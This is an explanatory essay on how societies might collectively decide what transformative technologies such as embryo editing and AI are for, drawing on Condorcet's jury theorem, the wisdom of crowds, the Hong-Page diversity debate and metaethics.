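# Deciding what transformative technology is for: collective intelligence, inclusion and the choice of future values

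## What does it mean to decide what a technology is for, and who decides now?

A transformative technology is one that is highly likely to change society significantly. The internet is the standard example, and gene editing and advanced AI are probably others. Such a technology can serve many purposes, and people disagree about which it ought to serve. Deciding what it is for means settling which purposes to pursue, permit and forbid. Collective intelligence is, roughly, a group's capacity to judge well and act on shared goals. Some researchers in that field now ask whether a whole society could decide together what a technology is for, instead of leaving the decision to the people who build and pay for it. Their work draws on philosophy, practical trials with members of the public, and social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's votes or rankings into one result.

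### One choice, three kinds of question

Deciding what human embryo editing is for means choosing whether it should serve treatment only, enhancement as well, or neither. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples whose families carry life-threatening inherited disorders. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to correct the mutations behind diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis before birth, though US law forbids making babies this way. Some people want to go further. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley, California, where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and also to make people smarter and stronger.

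Part of that choice depends on factual questions that experiments can settle, at least in principle, such as what an edit does to an embryo. The older tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and in several studies it caused large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that two new studies used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, with far more precision. Scientists still see significant obstacles before anyone could safely edit a viable embryo.

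Another part is the practical question of how to achieve a given purpose. Suppose a country wants the technology used for treatment but not enhancement. It would have to work out whether a regulator could enforce that limit when a clinic can use the same tool for both, whether a list of approved diseases would be enough, and who would follow the children's health for decades afterwards.

Other questions are about values, such as whether it is good for parents to choose a child's traits, and how much risk they may impose on a child who cannot agree to it. Laboratory results don't answer these questions, although they may well change how someone weighs them.

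In ordinary argument, people mix all of this up. Hunt writes that scientific consensus and the law in 70 countries have long treated germline editing (changes that pass to later generations) as too dangerous. That judgment combines an estimate of the risk with a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Base editing may lower the estimate, but it doesn't change the standard. Even perfectly safe editing would not resolve the worry about "designer babies" and, if anything, would make it more pressing.

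Even drawing the line between treatment and enhancement requires a value decision. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed the birth of two girls from embryos that he said he had edited to resist HIV. Giving a child resistance to an infection she does not have does not cure anything, but vaccines also give resistance, and few people call vaccination an enhancement.

### Judgements, preferences and values

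It helps to distinguish judgements, preferences and values. A *judgement* is a person's answer to a question. In the simplest case, the question has a correct answer, as does the question of how often base editing damages an embryo. A *preference* is what someone wants or would choose in a particular situation. A *value* is a standard people use to decide what is worth pursuing or protecting, and it usually outlasts any one choice.

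One person's judgments, preferences and values can conflict. A woman who carries the Huntington's mutation, for example, may judge embryo editing to be risky, still prefer it for her own child, and hold as a value that nobody should be able to buy advantages for their children. A clinic's order book would record only her preference.

*Elicitation* means finding out what people judge, prefer or value. The answers depend heavily on the wording: the same person could respond quite differently to "How likely is harm?", "Would you use it?" and "Should the law allow it?" *Aggregation* means combining many individual answers into one collective result by a rule. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would permit embryo editing for disease. A simple majority rule would permit it, but a rule requiring two-thirds for any change would keep the ban, even with the same opinions. The choice of rule is therefore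 partly a value choice too. *Deliberation* means exchanging reasons and information before judging or voting. Unlike aggregation, it can change people's opinions.

In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, Divya Siddarth agreed with the political theorist Rob Reich that democracy is fundamentally more than adding up preferences, because it also has to adjudicate conflicts over values. Yet the founding white paper of her own organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, groups values with preferences when it proposes to surface and combine "group beliefs, goals, values, and preferences". That is fine as a statement of ambition, but a method that works well for averaging people's guesses may be the wrong way to handle their values.

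### Two senses of collective intelligence

The phrase "collective intelligence" has been similarly ambiguous almost from the start. *Key defining concepts* (Boucher, Hallin and colleagues, 2023) cites the social innovation scholar Geoff Mulgan for what appear to be its earliest uses, both from the nineteenth century. Robert Graves, a doctor, used it to mean the advancing state of medical knowledge, while John Pumroy, a political philosopher, used it to mean popular sovereignty, the people's right to rule.

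In one sense, collective intelligence is accurate group judgement. Hiltz and Turoff, describing a computer conferencing system in 1978, defined it as a group's capability to decide at least as well as any single member. James Surowiecki's bestseller *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) opens with a crowd guessing the weight of an ox, where success is easy to check because the ox can be weighed. *What is Collective Intelligence?*, a guide from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), stays close to this sense in describing how people pool more information, ideas and insights than any of them has alone, though the agency also cautions about bias and power relations.

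In the other sense, collective intelligence is the capacity to set shared goals and carry them out. Mulgan defines it by whether a group can decide well, which for him includes choosing its aims and partners. The Collective Intelligence Project writes of a group's capacity to "construct and cooperate towards shared goals". There are no scales for measuring this capacity, but one can ask whether the members accept the goal, whether they achieved it, and whether they are glad of it later.

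A group can have either capacity without the other. An expert panel might estimate the risks of embryo editing accurately but have no mandate to decide on enhancement. If a country held a fair referendum on enhancement, most voters might still badly misjudge the risks. Choosing a technology's purposes takes both capacities, so evidence about guessing the weight of an ox can't be assumed to apply to the choice of goals.

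### "A society for all"

A goal is shared only within the group that sets it, so the size of the group matters. At the 1995 World Summit for Social Development in Copenhagen, governments agreed, on paper, to aim for "a society for all", whose members would all have rights, responsibilities and an active role. The United Nations' *World Summit for Social Development Programme of Action* calls this an inclusive society and bases it on human rights, respect for cultural and religious diversity, social justice and the special needs of disadvantaged groups, democratic participation and the rule of law. This definition requires more than a share of the benefits, because someone who receives a cheap treatment but never has a say in anything does not yet have an active role. The governments also agreed to take decisions "with the participation of those who will be affected" and to encourage research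 into how technological change affects social integration.

The United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goal 16*, one of governments' goals for 2030, repeats the aim: "peaceful and inclusive societies" with "effective, accountable and inclusive institutions at all levels". One of its targets is responsive, inclusive, participatory and representative decision-making. The UN tracks progress on that target through the indicator *16.07.02 Proportion of population who believe decision-making is inclusive and responsive*. Respondents rate how far the political system lets "people like you" have a say in what the government does. Across 83 countries, fewer than half of people believe they have a say, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), and in North America and Europe only about a third do. In 37 high-income countries, the figure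 is 27.3 per cent for women and 32.6 per cent for men. The indicator measures perceptions of government and does not cover the companies that build new technologies.

World leaders renewed the Copenhagen commitments in November 2025 (Mishra, 2025, *World leaders adopt Doha declaration to boost efforts on social development*). The clause on digital technology in the United Nations' *Doha Political Declaration* (2025) contains five commitments, on matters such as affordable access, better public services and protection from harm. None gives the public a say in what the technologies are for, although the declaration includes participation elsewhere as a general principle.

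### The transformative technology trilemma

The Collective Intelligence Project set out to apply participation directly to technology. Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched it with the white paper, as an incubator for new ways of governing transformative technology. This section opens with their definition of the term, and their examples are birth control, air travel and the internet. They object that such technologies affect vast numbers of people, but only a small proportion of those people, working from fairly narrow assumptions, determine their early course.

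They also argue that existing approaches fall into a trilemma among *progress* (advancing technological capabilities), *participation* (public input and self-determination) and *safety* (avoiding disproportionate risks). Each camp gives up one of these for another and keeps the third at a basic level.

| Failure | Gives up | To gain | Upsides the white paper grants | Downsides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
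| Capitalist acceleration | Safety | Progress | Decentralised decisions; investment in advances such as CRISPR | Spreading risks, such as startups editing pathogens; little public oversight |
| Authoritarian technocracy | Participation | Safety | Understanding and avoidance of risk; perhaps easier coordination in a pandemic | Illegitimacy; the known failures of central planning; the injustice of autocracy |
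| Shared stagnation | Progress | Participation | Shared power; protection of privacy; regulation of harm | Too little investment in, for example, nuclear power and medicines; weak large-scale coordination |

They propose two remedies. The first is *value elicitation*, which means finding better ways to learn and combine what people value. These range from citizens' assemblies (groups chosen by lottery that hear evidence and make recommendations) to online tools such as Pol.is, which civic technologists in Taiwan used to find statements that drew broad agreement. The second is to *remake technology institutions*. By default, new technologies are developed by startups funded by venture capital, a form that they think suits fast-growing firms with few assets and little accountability but is poorly suited to infrastructure that a society depends on. They suggest alternatives such as companies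 with capped returns. Both remedies are needed, because learning what people value changes nothing unless an organisation acts on it.

### Are the trade-offs real?

Siddarth and her co-founders claim that the rival camps assume a strict trilemma, in which no arrangement could deliver all three goods. They do not claim this themselves, and they look for a fourth path. We therefore need to check how often the goods really conflict.

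Participation and safety sometimes delay a technology. Siddarth's own example of participation is a kidney-matching algorithm whose designers drew on independent experts, outside audits and deliberative panels, a process that took ten years. She concedes that such a process will not work for everything. Safety testing also takes time, and families with Huntington's disease have to wait through each further year of testing on embryos.

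But the goods can rise together. Base editing is an advance in both capability and safety. China's zero-Covid policy, which the white paper classes as technocracy, ended in protests and an abrupt reversal. This suggests that safety measures without public consent can be brittle, although it is only one case and the outcome had many other causes. The most defensible reading is that the trade-offs are real with the tools available at a given time, and that better tools can ease them. Nobody has shown by how much. The white paper offers illustrations but no measurements, and it acknowledges that many promising mechanisms still lack data on how well they work in different settings.

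The list of failures is also incomplete. With three goods there are six ways to sacrifice one for another, and the white paper describes only three. It leaves out giving up progress for safety, as the legal bans on germline editing do. A secret state programme that raced for a new capability would give up participation for progress. The contents page of the PDF edition, the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP Whitepaper*, describes technocracy that way, but in the body text technocracy gives up participation for safety. This is probably an editing slip, but the difference matters because officials can shut the public out to go faster as easily as to be careful.

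"Basic participation" under capitalist acceleration consists of consumer choice and investor agency, so it excludes anyone who neither buys nor invests. This is a limited version of the "public input and self-determination" in the white paper's own definition.

The labels are unfair, or at least nobody would accept one as a description of their own view. A drug regulator trusts experts over popular votes without being authoritarian. A supporter of antitrust law may want *more* innovation, yet the white paper lists antitrust among the tools of stagnation. It also describes the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as advocating total global surveillance and sets it beside the Chinese Communist Party's response to Covid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed that hypothesis, argued conditionally that if some easily made technology could devastate civilisation, only extreme policing and global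 governance could reliably prevent it. The Collective Intelligence Project's shorter statement of its aims is easier to defend, because it uses kinder names (market-forward builders, risk-averse technocrats and participation-centered democrats) and claims only that each group "tends" to sacrifice something. The white paper does grant each camp real upsides, so its headings are more unfair than the analysis under them.

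### Who settles a technology's purposes today

The purposes of embryo editing are taking shape without a vote. Firms choose which projects to pursue, and investors choose which firms to fund. Origin Genomics, for example, has chosen to work on inherited disease. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the group that convened the Berkeley meeting, told Undark that one goal was to get investors talking to companies and scientists talking to entrepreneurs, while interested parents learned about the science. The physicist Stephen Hsu told attendees that future historians would highlight the meeting when they studied how humans "seized control of their own evolution". About 100 people attended, and the rules forbade them to reveal who else was there.

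States mostly set outer limits. Many forbid germline editing, and most countries restrict laboratory research on human embryos, usually to the first 14 days. Within those limits, buyers decide much of what a technology is for through what they will pay for. The pattern in AI is similar. In 2022, Siddarth named venture capital as AI's main funder and blamed it for short-term thinking and races between developers. *How AI Fails Us*, which she co-wrote, also argues that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decision-making in "an engineering elite".

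This arrangement has some merit. Markets let people with different values make different choices without asking permission, and elected governments answer to voters for the limits they set. But one family's purchase can change everyone else's position. If some parents could buy their children a real advantage, others might feel they had to do the same, whatever they thought of the practice. Governments accepted the general point at Copenhagen, in a United Nations text which states that social progress will not come "simply through the free interaction of market forces".

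To decide deliberately what its technologies are for, a society would have to answer three questions. How can it combine many people's judgements and values into one decision without distorting them? Whom must it include, when an edited gene can pass to people in other countries and to people not yet born? And how can it ensure the decision is carried out, when a company is free to ignore any recommendation not backed by a law, a contract or a funder?

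## When does a group judge better than its members?

When a question has a correct answer, we can check whether a group's combined judgement is closer to the truth than its members' separate judgements. The most famous test is the ox-guessing contest that opens Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*.

At a livestock show in Plymouth, England, visitors paid sixpence each to guess how much meat an ox would yield, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the roughly 800 entry cards and reported the results in *Vox Populi* (1907). He threw out 13 that were defective or illegible and put the other 787 in order. The median, the guess in the middle of the list, was 1,207 lb, less than 1 per cent above the true weight of 1,198 lb.

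A century later Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked these figures against Galton's papers and found small errors. The ox weighed 1,197 lb, the median guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean (the ordinary average) was exactly right at 1,197 lb. Individuals did much worse. A quarter guessed 1,162 lb or less and another quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more, so at least half missed by 35 lb or more, and only one person guessed the exact weight.

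Galton took this as a good sign for democracy. He thought the average competitor was probably as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, disagreed. He suspected that the great majority of entrants in such contests were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and estimated weights for a living. Nobody counted, so we don't know whether the crowd was ignorant or expert, though it matters a good deal. One contest can show only that a crowd's judgement is sometimes excellent, so we need some theory to say when it will be.

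### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest such theory is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, from 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, which a group settles by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two assumptions:

- *Competence*: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
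- *Independence*: learning that one voter is right or wrong tells us nothing about whether another is.

If both hold, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach the correct answer (comparing odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1.

Suppose each voter is independently right with probability 0.55. In a group of three, the probability that all three are right is 0.55³, or 0.166, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.575, slightly better than one person alone. The same method, counting every outcome with at least 51 correct votes, gives about 0.84 for a group of 101. For 1,001 voters, the probability is about 0.999. The votes are like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the right answer. The more tosses there are, the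 less likely it is that the share of correct ones falls below half by chance.

But if each voter is right with probability 0.45, a group of 101 gets the answer right only about 16 per cent of the time. A larger group magnifies whatever tendency its voters have, so adding people to a misinformed group makes it more likely to be wrong.

A secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because voters who have seen the same evidence can still make the same mistake. For example, if all the members of a panel on embryo editing rely on one laboratory test, and that test misses large deletions of DNA, the hundredth member will probably be wrong for the same reason as the first.

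One way to repair the independence assumption is to require independence only among cases with the same shared evidence. Once we know that the test was faulty, learning that one panellist was wrong may not help us predict whether another was. But the competence assumption then fails, because each panellist is more likely to be wrong than right in the cases where the test misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that the two assumptions are almost never justified together in real decisions.

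Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem that avoids the problem. Voters need only *tend* to be competent, meaning that their probability of being right is 0.55 at least as often as 0.45, 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and so on. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they no longer approach certainty. Suppose the shared evidence is helpful in nine cases out of ten, giving each voter a 0.55 probability of being right, and misleading in the tenth, reducing that probability to 0.45. One voter is then right 54 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 77.5 per cent, but no majority, however large the group, is right more than 90 per cent of the time. To do better, the group needs better evidence. Deliberation and education therefore matter in this version, though they seem hardly necessary in Condorcet's.

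All of this assumes equally competent voters. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two people who are each right 55 per cent of the time, their majority is right only about 75 per cent of the time. The three would do better to let the expert decide, if they knew who the expert was. Often they don't, and any proxy for competence, such as a university degree, can mislead them.

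### Why averaging works

When people give numbers instead of votes, a little algebra shows exactly how much a group gains from averaging. Call the true value *t*, any one person's estimate *x*, and the average of all the estimates *m*. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Now square both sides and average over everyone in the group. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*), but this averages to zero because deviations from a mean always cancel out. What remains is:

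average of (*x* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *m*)² + (*m* − *t*)²

The first term on the right is the variance, a measure of how far the estimates spread. Rearranging gives:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose three people estimate 40, 50 and 72 when the truth is 60. Their average estimate is 54, which is wrong by 6, so its squared error is 36. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 144, which average 214.67. The squared distances of the estimates from 54 are 196, 16 and 324, which average 178.67. Subtracting 178.67 from 214.67 gives 36, the squared error of the average estimate.

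It follows that, for any group, the squared error of the average estimate is never greater than the average squared error of the members. If the members all err in the same direction, though, averaging does not remove the error they share. The best member may also still be more accurate than the group, because the result compares the group only with its members' average performance.

The identity is often known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem, and Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, has used it to argue for diversity. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses him of a basic mathematical error in doing so, and stresses that ability and diversity play different roles in the identity. More variance does not necessarily mean less error, though the formula is easy to misread that way. Suppose the person who said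 40 had said 20. The variance rises from 178.67 to about 454, but the average squared error rises more, from 214.67 to about 615, and the group's answer is wrong by almost 13 instead of 6. Diversity helps only when the errors fall on different sides of the truth and offset one another.

### When people see one another's answers

The competitors in Galton's contest wrote their guesses on separate cards. In most real decisions, people hear what others think before making up their minds. In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of this by showing people one another's estimates. The estimates moved closer together, but the group's accuracy did not improve.

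The identity explains how both can happen. Suppose our three estimators each move halfway towards their average of 54, to 47, 52 and 63. Each is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 54. The average squared error and the variance have both fallen by 134, so the group's error is unchanged. The group may even be worse off, because anyone who sees three fairly similar answers will trust them more than they should.

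Social influence can also improve group estimates, as Becker and colleagues found in 2017 in decentralised networks, where no member is much better connected than the rest. For the average to improve, some people have to revise their estimates more than others, and in the right direction. If the person who said 40 moves halfway to the average and the other two don't change their estimates, the estimates become 47, 50 and 72, and the error of the average drops from 6 to under 4. This requires the people who are most wrong to be the most willing to change their minds, which is plausible if people who know more are also more confident, but it isn't guaranteed.

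A central figure can make the group's average less accurate. If the other two look only to the person who said 40, and each moves halfway towards that number, the average falls to 47 and the error more than doubles. A well-informed central figure would improve the average instead, so a centralised group's accuracy depends on how well informed that person is. The structure of a conversation therefore matters at least as much as whether people talk at all.

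### Does diversity beat ability?

So far diversity has meant a spread of answers, but it can also mean a variety of methods. The most influential result on variety of methods comes from Hong and Page (2004). In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they claimed that a randomly chosen team can outperform a team of the best individual performers. By diversity they meant differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, not necessarily differences of race, gender, age or life experience, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained at the time.

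Their model treats a problem as a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and a "problem solver" as a rule for moving from one solution to another. The solvers work as a relay: one improves the solution until it gets stuck, then another takes over, until nobody can move. The theorem needs several conditions:

- All solvers value the solutions in the same way, and there is a single best solution.
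- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and applying the same solver twice achieves no more than applying it once.
- Each solver, working alone, fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver can move on.
- One solver is the best on average, and there are unlimited copies of every solver.

Romaniega gives a small example that meets them, with four solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

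| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 reaches a value of 0.75 and the others 0.69. But from *a*, solver 1 gets only as far as *b*, and a second copy of solver 1 would get stuck in the same place. Solver 1 and the weaker solver 2 together can go from *a* to *b*, then *c*, then *d*, because solver 2 can move on from *b*.

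Hong and Page also ran a computer experiment. They arranged 2,000 points with random values in a circle and gave each solver three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which allows 6,840 different solvers. A team of ten random solvers found higher values than a team of the ten best. Page later wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), attacked both halves of the paper. She first showed that the theorem was false as stated. If two solutions have the same value, solvers can keep switching between them without finding a better one, so the proof needs an extra assumption that rules out ties.

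Her larger complaint was that the corrected theorem is trivial, which she illustrated with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, with solver 1 the best. Rolling the die 50 times almost certainly produces a team containing all six solvers, who together always succeed by assumption. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results almost certainly produces 50 copies of solver 1, which by assumption are no better than one copy and sometimes fail. The "diverse" team wins because it contains every solver, including the best, while the "able" team consists of one solver repeated. Real employers don't hire copies of one applicant, and 50 capable people would divide up the work instead of all doing the same thing.

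The theorem also doesn't explain the experiment. In the circle of 2,000 points, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest lies within the next 20 places. The chance of that is about 1 in 100, so the theorem's condition that some solver can always move on will nearly always fail. Thompson reproduced the experimental result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she assembled teams to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

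Defenders have mostly argued in support of the experiment. They rely on a mechanism that *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes well. Solvers with different methods search in different directions and are less likely to get stuck at the same point, while the best individual performers tend to resemble one another. Random teams are more varied than expert teams when, among other things, the problem has many false peaks and there are many possible ways to search. Thompson's test of maximum diversity is also less damaging than it sounds. Its measure counts the step lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different because no number is in the same position, even though both solvers use the same three steps. A better measure of diversity might give a different result.

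The criticisms of the theorem itself are harder to answer. Hong and Page illustrated it with an employer who must choose between the 20 highest scorers among 1,000 applicants and 20 applicants picked at random. Romaniega points out that the theorem instead compares the single best performer with a group that already contains everyone needed to beat that performer. He also proves an opposite theorem in the same style, "ability trumps diversity", by allowing members to disagree and reach deadlock and by giving the diverse group slightly less ability. He claims no social significance for this theorem, but it shows that which group wins depends on the assumptions chosen.

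*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication and analysis of the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes matter more than ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. The kind of task probably makes a large difference. According to the research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. A society assessing embryo editing has to estimate quantities and also solve difficult technical problems.

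### From diverse thinkers to democracy

The dispute matters outside mathematics and management mainly because it has become part of an argument for democracy. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that democracy is justified partly because it makes better decisions. In outline, she claims that political problems have better and worse solutions, and that groups find better ones when their members think in different ways. She holds that this cognitive diversity matters more than individual ability. Nobody can tell in advance which ways of thinking a future problem will require, so the safest way to have them available is to include many people. She concludes that an inclusive group should decide better than a small group of experts.

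Romaniega objects that Landemore relies on Hong and Page's theorem where its conditions do not hold. The theorem assumes that problem solvers share one standard of value, whereas citizens often disagree about what counts as a good outcome. In the theorem, the diverse group always reaches the right answer unanimously, unlike any real parliament. The theorem also assumes that everyone is competent enough never to make a solution worse. Romaniega argues that this assumption, taken seriously, would support a version of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

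These points remove the mathematical guarantee, but part of the argument holds without it. If we can't predict which knowledge a decision will need, we have a reason to consult widely. Parents who care for a child with Huntington's disease may know things about living with the illness that a panel of geneticists would never think to ask about. Whether such contributions outweigh the errors of less informed members is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from one decision to the next.

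A different difficulty, which Benson raised in 2021, is that cognitive diversity brings diminishing returns as problems grow in scope and complexity (summarised in Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). To see one way this could happen, suppose a decision depends on ten considerations and each participant knows one of them at random. Ten participants will cover about 65 per cent of them on average. If the decision depends on a hundred considerations, the same ten people will cover less than 10 per cent on average. Someone must also combine the considerations, which gets harder as their number grows.

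Some experimental evidence supports caution. *The more the merrier?*, a study of strategic problems, found that large groups might not be preferable when a problem is complex and its correct answer is hard to demonstrate. Anyone could see afterwards who was right about the ox, but in a complex dispute a member may have the right answer and fail to convince anybody. This weakens the case that wider inclusion automatically improves decisions, though it doesn't show that experts would do better, since they struggle with complex problems too. Landemore's argument looks strongest for problems where ordinary people have relevant knowledge that experts lack and where others can recognise a good contribution.

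The diversity that can help a group judge better is diversity in how its members think. A group can match the population by age, sex and income and still lack the perspectives that a problem needs. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified inferences when they confuse different kinds of diversity. Fairness may provide excellent reasons to make a group representative, but these are separate from whether the group will judge better.

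### Choosing the rule

Galton preferred the median because it gives each person an equal vote, so a majority considers any other number either too high or too low. The mean happened to be more accurate for his ox, and it is also more accurate for our three estimators, whose median is 50 and mean is 54 when the truth is 60. But one person can seriously distort the mean by exaggerating. If the person who said 72 wants a higher result and says 200 instead, the mean rises to nearly 97, while the median stays at 50.

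Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that when a group makes a single estimate, no member can pull the median towards their own view by exaggerating. They also extend Condorcet's theorem to show that the median becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that members are independent and equally skilled, and that each has less than a 50% chance of guessing too low and less than a 50% chance of guessing too high. This holds even if each member is unlikely to get the number exactly right. The median also works for answers such as "unlikely" and "very likely", which have an order but no meaningful average. Its main drawback is that when a group answers several connected questions, the medians can contradict one another.

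The choice of rule should depend on the purpose of the exercise. The competitors in the contest Galton studied could win a prize only by being accurate, so they had no reason to exaggerate. At a hearing on embryo editing, a company might gain from a low estimate of the risk and a campaign group from a high one.

Suppose a regulator wants a group to estimate how often a particular edit damages embryos. The members must know enough that their errors do not all lean the same way, so a random sample of people who have heard only the company's account would not be suitable. Their errors must also be at least partly independent, so they should draw on several laboratories and different tests, and write down a first estimate before they confer. Their differences must be relevant to the question. A statistician who can spot a flawed trial will probably add more to a team of embryologists than another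 embryologist from the same laboratory. If any member stands to gain from a high or low answer, the regulator should take the median of the estimates.

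## Can a group be right about values, as it can about facts?

Condorcet's jury theorem and the algebra of averaging both assume that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. A butcher could find the ox's weight with a set of scales. If we asked the same 787 people whether parents should be free to choose a child's height, we could count their votes, but we couldn't check the result by measuring anything. Whether the group can be right, and not merely agree, depends on what values are, which is the subject of metaethics.

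Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask who should choose the principles that AI systems follow. They list three things nobody knows for certain: whether there is any truth about what we ought to do, whether it is the same for everyone, and whether anyone has a reliable way to find it. People often cite this uncertainty as a reason to consult the public, because no expert can claim to know the right values. But those who also cite the jury theorem are assuming that there is a right answer for the majority to find. They can consistently think this answer is hard to know, but they can't rely on the theorem if they doubt that it exists.

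### If there are moral facts

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are correct, the theorem applies to values in principle, provided its assumptions of competence and independence hold.

That proviso is hard to check for values. We can test people's estimates of embryo damage against laboratory results, but we have no list of correct answers to ethical questions, and people who grew up in the same society tend to share its mistakes. Most Europeans in 1700 took slavery for granted, so polling more of them would have made the wrong answer more likely.

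Realism doesn't favour the public over experts either. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the experts could also vote. Eleven ethicists who are each independently right 70 per cent of the time would reach a correct majority about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for 101 citizens who are each right 55 per cent of the time. But nobody knows how often ethicists are right, and it could be as little as 30 per cent of the time.

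A decision-maker who is unsure which moral theory is true could also decide without a vote. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a rule that weights each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to lift a ban on genetic enhancement. She is 60 per cent confident in a view on which allowing it is mildly good (+10) and 40 per cent confident in one on which it is seriously wrong (−30). The expected value of lifting the ban is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. Keeping it scores zero, so she keeps it, although she thinks the permissive view is more likely to be true. A colleague whose confidence is split 80 to 20 gets +2 and lifts the ban. The rule requires a common scale for rival theories, and it does not specify whose confidence should count.

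### If values come out of deliberation

Constructivists think a moral claim is correct if people would accept it after reasoning together in suitable conditions, such as being well informed and free from threats. Pragmatists, following John Dewey, add that people must try out principles by living under them.

It matters whether this reasoning is imaginary or real. If the right values are those that people *would* agree on in ideal conditions, an actual group can get them wrong. The jury theorem could even apply, with voters guessing how an ideal discussion would end. But if the right values are whatever people *do* agree on after a fair process, no right answer exists until the process ends, and the result can be wrong only if the process was flawed.

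### If values express attitudes or belong to a culture

Expressivists hold that "enhancement is wrong" expresses disapproval rather than describing a fact. On the simplest version of this view, 60 people who disapprove are no nearer the truth than 40 who approve, and a vote only settles what to do. The group can still make mistakes, because its members may disapprove due to false beliefs about what an edit does, or hold attitudes that conflict with one another. More sophisticated versions also allow that some attitudes are better than others.

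Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only by the standards of a particular culture. If so, a good survey could discover a culture's values quite accurately. But if a culture's standards are simply what most of its members believe, every reformer, including the first abolitionists, is wrong by definition until most members agree with her. Relativism also has trouble with technologies that cross borders. One country could rightly permit germline editing while its neighbour rightly forbids it, but their citizens could still have children together and so pass edited genes into the population of the country that forbids it.

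### Anderson on how the powerful learn they are wrong

Condorcet opposed slavery but wanted to end it gradually, because he feared that sudden emancipation would ruin the economy and the slaveholders. Under his scheme, most people born into slavery in his day would have worked unpaid for decades. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately, arguing that existing arrangements violated their rights, and he admitted that slavery violated rights too. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who tells this story in the podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Examining Ethics, 2018), thinks the difference shows bias.

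Anderson takes moral principles to be those that "we can will together". Which principles people can accept is partly an empirical matter, and she thinks armchair philosophers are badly placed to discover it. Imagining how we would respond to a situation is only "simulated deliberation", and even real deliberation often ends in regret. Powerful people make a more predictable error. They can impose rules on others and ignore the complaints, so they come to believe the rules suit everyone. Averaging the opinions of more slaveholders would not have corrected this error, because they all erred in the same direction.

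In her account, *contention* corrects such errors. People who suffer under a rule reject it in ways that the powerful can't ignore. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping north, and there was no flow of free workers going south to become slaves. Slaves also broke tools and walked off plantations, while abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* gives Anderson's example of John Newton, a devout man who took part in the slave trade without moral qualms. He looked back on it with horror only late in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

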